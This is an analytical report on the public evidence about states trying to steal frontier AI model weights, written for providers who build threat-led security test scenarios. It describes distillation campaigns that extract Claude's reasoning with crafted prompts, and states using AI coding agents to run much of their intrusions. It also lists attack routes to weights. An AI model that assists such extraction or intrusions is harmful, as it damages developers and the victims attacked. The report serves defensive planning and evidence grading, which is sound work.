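No public source documents a state stealing the weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time). Much is public about other attempts to obtain AI developers' assets, but officials and journalists describe very different events in similar words. A phishing email to a researcher, an engineer copying files for a foreign government, and millions of questions sent to a chatbot can all be called AI theft, but each would lead a threat intelligence provider to a different scenario.

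The evidence also varies in strength, both on whether an event happened and on whether a state was behind it. A victim or a court may have confirmed the event, a single security company may have reported it, or an official may have asserted it without giving details. Some of the best-documented events have only weak evidence of state involvement.

### State hackers who use AI models

Many recent reports that mention both states and AI developers are about hackers using the developers' products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used Google's Gemini models in late 2025 to research targets, write phishing emails and debug code. APT31, a Chinese group, had Gemini act as a security expert and analyse weaknesses in specific American targets.

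Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude models to run much of its phishing and to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group APT29. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies and defence bodies, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that Google published findings in September 2026 about Chinese hackers who run AI inside networks they have breached.

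These reports are good evidence of how the groups work, but poor evidence that a state wants to break into Anthropic or Google, because a group can use a company's product without intending to attack the company. A provider would be mistaken to cite them to show intent against a developer. At least one group, though, has both used a developer's products and targeted a developer.

### Attacks on developers' staff and networks

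In October 2024, OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had used ChatGPT for research and scripting while sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with a fault and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described emails from the same group in May 2024. It knew of fewer than ten recipients, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, and guessed that the group wanted non-public information about generative AI.

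This is probably the clearest public case of a suspected state group targeting a frontier developer's staff. Two companies saw the campaign from different positions and agreed on its targets. Neither tied the group to a particular state service, and because the attack failed early, nobody learned what the operators would have done next. A provider can use the case to set a scenario's objective and first step, but not to model persistence.

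OpenAI had suffered a more successful intrusion a year earlier, with no known link to a state. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into an internal forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual.

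Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state espionage groups it tracks. This finding is about attacks on models and AI products, so it does not rule out that a state got into the office networks, email or code of the people who build them. It also cannot cover groups that Google does not track or intrusions it did not notice. The same report advertises Google's security services, but that does not explain the finding, because a company selling protection would gain little by playing down attacks.

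### The 58% figure for the technology sector

The most quoted statistic on this subject concerns technology companies in general. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reported that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. It found that five of these groups (Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda) each targeted technology more than any other industry.

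TechInformed gives CrowdStrike's full breakdown as 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. It reports that CrowdStrike left out Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, because its volume would have skewed the data. Famous Chollima accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person operates inside the victim's network. If both sets of percentages describe the same pool of intrusions, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. The exclusion is defensible, since Famous Chollima mostly wants salaries for the North Korean regime, but a provider should mention it when using the 58% figure.

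The sample may also be small. CrowdStrike's public summaries give percentages without counts, and the smallest number of intrusions that fits all four percentages is 41 (24 Chinese, 9 North Korean, 6 Iranian and 2 Russian). The true total could be a multiple of that. If it is 41, each additional case would move China's share by a percentage point or more.

CrowdStrike's technology sector includes hardware makers, IT services and consulting firms, semiconductor companies and software companies. The company's public summaries name no frontier AI developer as a victim and do not mention model weights, so none of the intrusions behind the 58% figure can be publicly identified as involving either. Some of the unnamed victims may be AI developers.

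The examples CrowdStrike gives have little to do with AI. Sunrise Panda targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly email systems that might give access to government communications. Murky Panda tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations across many sectors. Warp Panda repeatedly broke into North American technology companies and kept its access. This example is the closest to what an AI developer would fear, but CrowdStrike does not describe what Warp Panda took.

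CrowdStrike also inferred in its blog post, from China's strategic goals, that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", but in its press release CrowdStrike (2026) stated as fact that Chinese groups were escalating espionage to steal AI capabilities that China could not build fast enough. The company sells protection against such groups, so a provider would do better to rely on the blog post. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejected "vilification and smears".

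The figures still support part of a scenario, since they show that several Chinese groups target technology companies more than any other sector and that at least one can keep access to their networks. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) cites another CrowdStrike publication, which found that intrusions by state groups into cloud environments rose 266% in 2025. Developers train and serve many of their models in such environments. CrowdStrike's evidence does not establish that any group was looking for an AI model.

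### Employees, contractors and job applicants

The strongest court evidence concerns an insider, former Google software engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Starting in May 2022, Ding had copied to a personal account thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Google did not confront him until December 2023. By then, he had founded an AI company in China and applied to a Shanghai government talent programme. A colleague had used Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

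The economic espionage charge requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government asked for it. The verdict therefore shows that an employee hoped a state would reward him, not that an intelligence service recruited and directed him. A provider could confidently base the access, timescale and kind of material in an insider scenario on the Ding case, but would have to infer the recruiter. Ding took designs for the infrastructure behind the models, not the weights, so the case counts as theft of know-how under RAND's distinction between stealing weights and stealing know-how.

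Insiders take secrets to commercial rivals as well. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. The case involved no state, but it suggests that a test scenario about a departing engineer would be plausible whether the files went to a state or a competitor.

State operators may find it easier to place contractors than employees at an AI developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. These included Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models at the time, which the workers could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. The workers took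 no weights and did not reach the company's core networks, and Anthropic reported no state link.

Anthropic made an admission in the same document that is more useful to a scenario writer. Outside vendors had vetted roughly 50,000 people with access to its feedback platforms, and before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of those vendors. They could then have talked to models with some safeguards off, which falls short of access to the weights. But Anthropic itself has confirmed that this route existed, and providers seldom have such confirmation for a state's possible route into a company.

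North Korea has shown that a state can place people in technology companies in large numbers. Members of the North Korean group Famous Chollima used AI-enhanced identities and American front companies to get remote jobs. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Koreans had obtained such jobs at more than 100 American companies. The FBI had warned in January 2025 that these workers also copied proprietary data. CrowdStrike does not name a frontier AI developer among the employers. The operation is mainly meant to earn money, and an intelligence service that wanted model weights would have to get its people into far more sensitive jobs than most remote contractors hold.

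Google's analysts also described UNC2970, a North Korean group that impersonates corporate recruiters. It used Gemini to research cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Nobody has publicly linked the group to attacks on AI developers, but engineers at those developers hear from many genuine recruiters, so the same pretext would suit an attack on them.

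### Suppliers and open-source packages

A supply-chain attack in March 2026 reached OpenAI, a frontier developer. The attackers slipped malicious code into Axios, a JavaScript package that CrowdStrike says is downloaded 100 million times a week. CrowdStrike attributes the attack to Stardust Chollima, a North Korean group. OpenAI disclosed in April that one of its automated workflows for signing Mac applications had downloaded the malicious version. It replaced the signing certificate as a precaution and found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or its intellectual property.

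The incident shows that code from a state-linked attacker can run in a developer's build systems without the state choosing that developer as a target. OpenAI was one of a very large number of organisations exposed, so the incident does not show that North Korea was interested in it specifically. A scenario in which a state picks a package because AI companies depend on it would extend the documented case only slightly.

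A second campaign, which put malicious code into 350 repositories on GitHub, is weaker evidence because nobody has identified the actor behind it.

Frontier developers also depend on large cloud companies. In January 2024, Microsoft, which then supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of senior executives and security staff. It later said the group had also entered some source code repositories. American and British agencies agree on who was responsible. The group seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about it, and Microsoft did not report any access to AI models. CrowdStrike has found that Chinese groups break into technology companies partly to reach their customers. A provider writing a scenario for an AI developer therefore has good evidence for using a cloud company as a top-tier state actor's route to the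 developer, although the known cases had other objectives.

### Copying a model through its public interface

The largest body of evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Researchers use it legitimately on their own models. Companies that use it without permission especially want the teacher's reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps before its answer, so the teacher's developers hide or summarise those steps.

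Distillation trains a separate student model to approximate some of the teacher's behaviour, while the teacher's weights stay on its owner's servers. The attacker gets only a partial copy and has to keep querying the developer's own service, where the developer can detect and block the accounts. Stealing the weights would instead give the attacker the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

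Google saw many such attempts in 2025. In one campaign, attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in progress and protected the reasoning. It traced the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state groups.

Anthropic has published much more detail. It first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, as ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026) reported. By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published volumes for five of them:

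| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

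The other two were SenseTime, which bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which set up a reseller of American models through a shell company. Some of the techniques were elaborate. One company tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to find which ones made Claude disclose its reasoning, then used those in a larger campaign.

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According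 to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory matches each company with the models it targeted and explains how it disguised its requests. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's list, but this is limited confirmation because the agencies probably drew on the developers' own records.

The evidence that companies did this is therefore strong, but the evidence that the Chinese state did is much thinner. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies judged the companies acted "likely with Chinese government" awareness, which doesn't necessarily mean the government ordered the campaigns. In their advisory, the agencies also took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. China has rejected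 the accusations.

One detail in Anthropic's account is evidence against close state direction. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. The requests included surveillance footage from a user Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military, and material from engineers building a police case system. An intelligence service running the operation is unlikely to have sent its own side's secrets to an American company, but businesses trying to save money and improve their models might well have done so.

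A writer at Lawfare also questions how deliberate the collection is, and describes the logs used for distillation as a by-product of a profitable grey market in access to American models. SenseTime's purchases fit that description, but Alibaba's campaign does not, because its operators added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and has urged American lawmakers to penalise them.

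Distillation is a poor basis for a threat-led test scenario about state operators. The attackers are mostly companies, they enter through the service that the developer sells, and the staff who monitor customer accounts are the ones who would notice. A developer has good reasons to test those defences, but the results would not show whether an intruder could reach the weights.

### Grading the evidence

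| Event | Who vouches for it | Evidence of a state's part | Frontier weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | OpenAI, and Proofpoint for the same group | Both suspected a Chinese group; neither named a service | No |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Unnamed insiders, through a newspaper | None known | No |
| Chinese intrusions into technology companies, 2025–26 | CrowdStrike alone | CrowdStrike's attribution, with little public detail | None reported |
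| Ding's theft from Google | A jury | Intent to benefit the Chinese state, without proof that it directed him | No |
| North Koreans in remote jobs | US prosecutors, the FBI and CrowdStrike | Strong | None reported |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | None reported | No |
| Malicious Axios package at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Security companies blame a North Korean group | No evidence of it |
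| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Microsoft | Strong | None reported |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | The developers and US agencies | Agencies assert likely awareness and infer a role in industrial policy | No, the method cannot reach them |

No row in the table combines a frontier developer as the chosen target, a confirmed state attacker and an attempt on the weights. A provider who wants that scenario has to combine cases, for example by taking the motive from the phishing of OpenAI's staff and the attack route from the Microsoft case. Evidence supports each part, but the combination is the provider's inference, so the threat intelligence report should show which details come from which case.

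### What the lack of a public weight theft can show

Model weights have leaked before. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of the French company's models. The public knows about both leaks because the people responsible published the files, whereas a state that stole weights would want to keep them to itself.

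A theft of model weights would become public only if the developer or a government noticed it, worked out that the weights had been copied, and disclosed it. Copying leaves the original file in place, so nothing stops working. Some intrusions go undetected for more than a year, and OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems from the public for over a year even though it believed no state was involved.

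How much the lack of a public case should lower the estimated probability of a theft depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of a public case, that some state has stolen frontier weights, and let *q* be the probability that such a theft would be public by now. Given that no case is public, the probability of a theft is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). If *p* is 30% and *q* is 80%, the probability falls to about 8%. If *q* is 10%, it falls only to about 28%. These numbers are invented, but what is known about how top-tier operations come to light suggests that *q* is closer to 10%.

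Strong defences do not explain the silence either. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). That level may stop criminal groups but not highly skilled state hackers. The report is not conclusive. Reuters could not verify it, and Anthropic disputes the assessments, which it says RAND carried out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

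Anthropic's own position is close to the newspaper's, however. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company reported that its security is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-day flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer has security that meets that standard. This is an unusually clear admission of vulnerability, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has lost anything.

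The distillation campaigns offer some indirect evidence that the companies running them did not have stolen weights. If Alibaba had a copy of the Claude models it was querying, it would have had little reason to maintain thousands of fake accounts and send up to 3 million requests a day to extract their reasoning. This inference applies only to those companies and models. A Chinese intelligence service could hold stolen weights without sharing them with Alibaba, or could have stolen a different developer's model.

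Distillation may also affect how much a state wants the weights. Anthropic argues that identity checks, limits on customers who ask it not to keep their data, and defences against distillation all make it harder to copy a model through ordinary access, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This is a forecast from a company with an interest in better protection, but the economic reasoning is sound, and a TIBER-EU provider could cite it when describing an adversary's plausible next move. So far, companies have been observed responding to tighter defences by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group, and Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's well-guarded Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's. Nobody has publicly shown a company, or a state acting on its behalf, moving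 from distillation to trying to steal the weights.

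## What can fill the gaps when public intelligence is thin?

A provider writing about a state that wants model weights can document a motive and several ways in, but no public case shows how the state's intelligence service would reach the weights. The provider can fill this gap by drawing on groups of similar actors, similar victims, estimates of what an attacker could afford, an official description of the adversary, developers' private records or government intelligence.

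### Profiling a class of actor

The European and British schemes both accept a profile of a class, such as one country's intelligence services, when the evidence does not support a named group. Of the three kinds of intelligence the ECB distinguishes, a class profile best supports strategic intelligence, which covers who would attack and why. Services of one country answer to the same government, so evidence about the motives of one helps in judging the motives of the others. A class profile is less help with operational intelligence, which describes how an adversary runs its campaigns, and tactical intelligence, which covers the tools and methods it uses to break in, because campaigns and tools can differ completely between services.

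Among the Chinese groups CrowdStrike tracks, for example, Murky Panda tried common passwords at hundreds of organisations, while Warp Panda kept its access to the companies it broke into. A profile that merges the two describes an attacker that is both noisy and patient, which may not match any real team. The red team could then imitate whichever habit suited it and still claim to follow the profile.

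A provider could also define the class by the kind of operation. RAND's capacity levels grade operations, so "top-priority thefts by the most capable states" could be a class, which would let the provider learn from operations linked to several countries. This class has the opposite weakness, because the governments in it want different things. The provider could therefore take the motive from the country's services and the methods from comparable operations, as long as the report keeps the two separate.

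### Borrowing cases from comparable victims

State groups have broken into many companies that resemble an AI developer in some respect. The table shows what a provider could reasonably borrow from three kinds of company.

| Victim | Public cases | What carries over | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Similar login systems and staff; often a supplier to the developer | The groups mainly wanted email |
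| Telephone company | Salt Typhoon | Long, quiet access through network equipment | The group wanted a continuing supply of new call records |
| Chip company | Attacks on Taiwanese semiconductor firms | The motive, which is technology for the state's own industry | A stolen chip design needs a factory, whereas stolen weights are useful at once |

The telephone cases resemble weight theft more closely than they seem to. Developers release better models every few months, so a state that wanted each new one would have as much reason to stay in the network as Salt Typhoon did. A thief who wanted only one set of weights could copy it once and leave.

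Past attacks on an organisation's suppliers are stronger evidence than attacks on similar companies. The ECB tells providers to ask which of the organisation's suppliers have been compromised before, and what opportunities that creates for attackers. If a developer trains its models in Microsoft's cloud, the Microsoft intrusions are direct evidence of the threats it faces.

Borrowing cases from other industries is risky because there are so many to choose from. A provider who has already decided on a phishing scenario can find a phishing precedent in any industry. One safeguard is to set the criteria for a comparable victim, such as similar assets or shared suppliers, before looking for cases, and to report the comparable cases in which the attackers used a different method.

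### Starting from the attacker's resources

Another approach is to set aside past victims and consider what a well-funded attacker could do. The 2024 RAND report on model weights lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards stealing the weights, in nine categories. They include using stolen passwords, bribing staff, compromising suppliers and, at the extreme, taking over the site by military force.

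RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its researchers listed an attack vector if they found evidence of successful use in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. They also listed a few advanced vectors without public evidence because several experts testified that states had used them. The list therefore draws indirectly on some secret knowledge, which a provider can cite but cannot check.

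The experts also helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker, based on how likely a single operation using it is to succeed. Eight vectors are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for leading states. A provider could use these eight to decide what distinguishes a top-tier scenario from an ordinary one.

The scores are least reliable for the two highest attacker levels, where a provider needs them most, because experts agreed much less about these than about weaker attackers. They differed little on digital break-ins but gave very varied answers on four other categories, which contain 18 of the 38 vectors: unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The scores also generally assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, so they probably overstate the chance of success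 against a better-defended developer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to 44 vectors for the theft of algorithmic insights. The 20 experts in their study rated human intelligence, along with weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. This rating supports including an insider in a scenario even where no state case exists. The rating does not fully apply to the theft of weights, because an employee can memorise an idea but not terabytes of numbers.

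A list like this is useful for spotting omissions. If a provider's scenarios all start with email, the provider can use the list to check whether it has good reason to leave out the other routes. But the list doesn't show which routes to choose, because each vector is a single technique and a real campaign combines several. Choosing just three of the 38 vectors gives 8,436 possible combinations. A top-tier state could afford most of these, though many would be beyond a criminal gang's budget. Only the state's motive and tolerance for risk can narrow the choice, and the provider needs other sources for those.

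Many of the vectors are also hard to test. The Bank of England gives physical attacks as an example of scenarios that may fall outside a CBEST test and suggests that firms explore them separately.

RAND's researchers think their assessment may well be too low. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If so, a provider that relied only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often and how easily states use advanced methods. This is a good reason to include resource-based scenarios, but it doesn't help in choosing them.

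### Design-basis threats in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. Few groups have attacked a nuclear power station, so an operator cannot use past attacks to work out how many guards it needs. Governments instead write a design-basis threat, an official description of the adversary that a site must be able to defend against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has had one in its regulations since 1979 and reviews it regularly.

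Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the design basis threat covers the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use. The public version is general. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposed revision, put the details in "adversary characteristics documents" that the public cannot read. The NRC's final rule (2007) required operators to defend against these adversaries "with high assurance" and to base their site security plans on them.

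The 2007 revision assumed more capable attackers, who could work in several teams and enter from several points (Congressional Research Service, 2012). It also added attackers "willing to kill or be killed" (World Nuclear News, *NRC updates terrorism regulations*) and covered attacks by land, water and the internet, but not by air.

The nuclear system includes something very like a threat-led test. Under a 2005 law, the NRC must hold a "force-on-force" exercise at each nuclear power plant at least every three years, which is also the usual interval under TIBER-EU. A mock enemy tries to enter the plant's most sensitive area and simulate damage to key safety equipment. Since the official description defines the enemy, nobody has to prove that a specific terrorist group plans to attack that plant.

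If a government published a description of an attacker, an AI developer would not need a long record of attacks to build a scenario. The description might, for example, be of someone trying to steal model weights who has one recruited employee, one previously unknown flaw in a network device and a year to work. These details are invented, but a red team could use them directly. The control team would supply an insider's account and simulate the flaw. Every developer would face the same attacker, so a provider could no longer choose an easy one to please its client.

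The method requires someone to decide how strong the adversary should be, and that decision is partly political. One NRC commissioner described the threat as a composite of features that private security forces should "reasonably" have to defend against. Critics have argued that the NRC should assume larger attacks. An official profile of an attacker trying to steal model weights might similarly reflect what a private company could afford to stop, leaving out the most capable state operations because no company could stop them alone. Developers could then meet the standard and remain exposed to the adversary that worries governments most.

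A fixed description can also become outdated. The NRC reviews the threat environment every year and sends advisories to selected operators, but it updates its detailed guidance less often. Utility Dive reported that the NRC's guide on protecting plants from cyber attack was 13 years old when the agency updated it. A gap that long is tolerable for explosives and vehicles, which change slowly, but attackers' software changes too quickly for it.

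No government has published a design basis threat for model weights. RAND's capacity levels are the closest public substitute, but RAND presents its security benchmarks as information for companies, not as a compliance regime. Much of the procedure for governments already exists in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), which gives them a step-by-step method covering computer security as well as physical attacks. A separate RAND report draws lessons for frontier AI from how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards.

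### Developers' own incident data

AI developers hold evidence that no outside provider can buy, including blocked phishing emails, suspicious job applicants, unexplained logins and accounts they have banned. CBEST and TIBER-EU already ask the tested organisation to give the provider examples of recent attacks. An AI developer could do the same, replacing a general claim about state interest with a record of who had approached its staff.

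One company's record is still short, so several developers could pool theirs. OpenAI and Proofpoint each saw part of the SweetSpecter phishing campaign, and together they described its targets more clearly than either could alone. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

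Suppose a state service targets five developers in the same way, and each has a 20% chance of noticing. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is about 67%. If all five rely on the same security product and the service knows how to evade it, the probability stays near 20%. Pooling their findings helps most when the developers' defences differ, and it cannot reveal an attack that none of them detected.

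Bank regulators offer a partial model. After a round of CBEST tests, they publish anonymised findings, with input from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), to help firms that did not take part. Anonymity is easier to protect among many banks than among a handful of frontier developers. If a shared report described an attack on a company training an unusually large model, competitors might guess which company it was.

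Commercial rivalry also makes firms cautious about disclosure. *Managing cyber risk* (Gracie, 2014) argued that firms should collaborate on cyber threats instead of competing, and that silence about them "would be a cause not for comfort but for concern". AI developers have been selective about what they reveal, as OpenAI was about its 2023 intrusion. Disclosure can embarrass a company, invite lawsuits and reveal to the attacker what the company has noticed.

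The test must also stay secret from the security staff. If the control team suddenly asked them for every suspected state intrusion in the past three years, they might guess why. A developer that already contributed routinely to a shared record could let the provider use that record without making an unusual request.

### What governments could contribute

When Gracie launched CBEST, he promised the "best available threat intelligence from government and elsewhere". He said it was the only testing that drew intelligence directly from British government agencies, with support from commercial providers, and that this would keep the simulated threats up to date. CREST's president, Ian Glover, told ITPro that government and commercial providers would assess which actors were a genuine threat to important financial institutions.

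CBEST's published process now gives government agencies a smaller role:

| Date | Role of government intelligence in a CBEST test |
|---|---|
| 2014, at launch | Direct feed from British agencies, with commercial providers in support |
| 2016 guide | Where required, GCHQ reviews the draft reports and presents its own findings at the workshop |
| 2024 guide | The regulator reviews the reports; the firm can receive NCSC warnings; the NCSC contributes to general reviews afterwards |

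In 2016 the provider could not finalise its reports until it had dealt with any GCHQ comments, according to the Bank of England. Under the 2024 guide, the regulator instead checks whether the organisation has registered with the NCSC's Early Warning Service, which is free and includes government feeds that are not available elsewhere. The service alerts an organisation's defenders to threats against their own network. These alerts could reveal an unnoticed intrusion, but they are not designed to show a scenario writer what a foreign intelligence service intends.

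The 2024 guide does not explain the change, and agencies may still advise regulators informally. But an intelligence provider can no longer count on an expert with access to secret sources to review its choice of adversary.

Clearance rules would make it hard to return fully to the original promise. In the United States, people may see classified information only after they have been officially found eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have been judged to need the information. Britain also vets people and limits access to those who need it. A provider could employ a few cleared analysts, but they could not simply copy what they learned into a report for uncleared colleagues.

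Threat-led testing depends on sharing information. In 2016 the Bank of England forbade intelligence providers to give the red team redacted versions of their reports, because the testers needed all the details to plan properly. The regulator can also see drafts on request. Under TIBER-EU, the ECB wants the organisation's own intelligence team to receive the report after the test. If a scenario relied on even one classified sentence, the control team, the red team, the regulator and the defenders might all need permission to read it.

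An agency could still help in three ways. It could give security clearances to a few people at the developer and both providers, and brief them orally. It could release a version of the intelligence that leaves out sources and methods. Or it could review the provider's draft, as GCHQ did, and say which scenarios it found unrealistic, without explaining why.

An agency review without explanations reveals the least and fits the existing process well. But readers would have to trust a judgement they could not examine, and the golden thread would lead back to an anonymous official's advice instead of evidence. Advice to drop a scenario would also reveal something, because the testers could infer that the agency did not expect that state to attack in that way. The provider could record such changes as "government advice, evidence not available" so that nobody mistook them for its own findings.

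The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats some of its threat details as "safeguards information", which is unclassified but restricted to people who need it and have passed a background check. A similar category could let a government tell AI developers and their testers more than it could publish, without requiring full clearances for everyone. The most sensitive intelligence would still be unavailable.

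AI developers also lack a regulator like the Bank of England to connect them with the agencies. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes that the US National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the agency would help detect and analyse threats. The results could also help scenario writers, if the partnership's terms let developers share them with their providers.

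Governments would be a poor source of information about their own intelligence services and those of close allies. RAND warns that developers in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies will find it much harder to protect their model weights than its general analysis implies. A provider would need independent evidence to profile these services.

### State operators and AI agents

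AI has made it harder to keep any of these sources current. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

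The operators used fairly ordinary methods, relying mostly on widely available security tools, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. The speed and division of labour were new. The agent could send thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic published no technical indicators that other companies could use to look for the same group, so the account rests largely on Anthropic's own records.

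Later cases extended the pattern to Russian espionage operators using Claude, Chinese hackers running AI inside breached networks, and an open-source AI tool used in the suspected Chinese attack on American agencies. The shift to open tools matters for intelligence providers because Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through the attackers' use of its service, while an operator who runs an open model on private machines leaves no records with an AI company.

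On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The finding covers attackers in general and only attacks that came to light, so it is weak evidence of what a top-tier service could do with AI in secret.

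If the finding also holds for state services, a profile's list of tactics will stay accurate longer than its timetable. Suppose an intruder used to take five days to move from the first computer to a more important system, and an AI agent cuts this to five hours. A security team that investigates alerts within a day would have stopped the slower intrusion but not the faster one, although both used the same techniques. A red team working from the old profile would wait several days before making that move and so overestimate the defenders.

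The rise that the NCSC described took less than three months. On CBEST's nominal schedule, the oldest evidence is nearly six months old by the end of the attack phase. Publication adds to the delay. For example, Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign in mid-September and disclosed it two months later. A provider can keep the same motive throughout the test, but it should review the tempo, the tools and the number of simultaneous attacks at the handover and during the attack phase.

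Speed can be a disadvantage to a state service, though, because an agent that sends several requests a second is easy to notice. A service that wants to stay hidden for a year might use AI mainly to research the target's staff, write software and sort stolen documents. A scenario about a patient adversary should not make it noisy just because the technology allows it.

### Forecasts that stay close to the evidence

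These sources all describe past events or general capabilities, but a test concerns an attack that has not happened. Gracie reminded firms in 2014 that "just because it has not happened, does not mean it will not." If a provider imagined attacks without any constraint, however, its scenarios would no longer be based on evidence.

Providers can limit the guesswork by starting with a documented operation and changing one element at a time. For example, a provider could start with the attack that reached Microsoft's email and source code, and forecast the same kind of group entering the same kind of supplier to reach a developer's model weights. Only the target changes, and the provider can defend that change by pointing to the value of the weights. If the forecast also gives the group an unknown hardware flaw, a recruited guard and an AI agent that makes all the decisions, the provider has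 to defend four separate changes.

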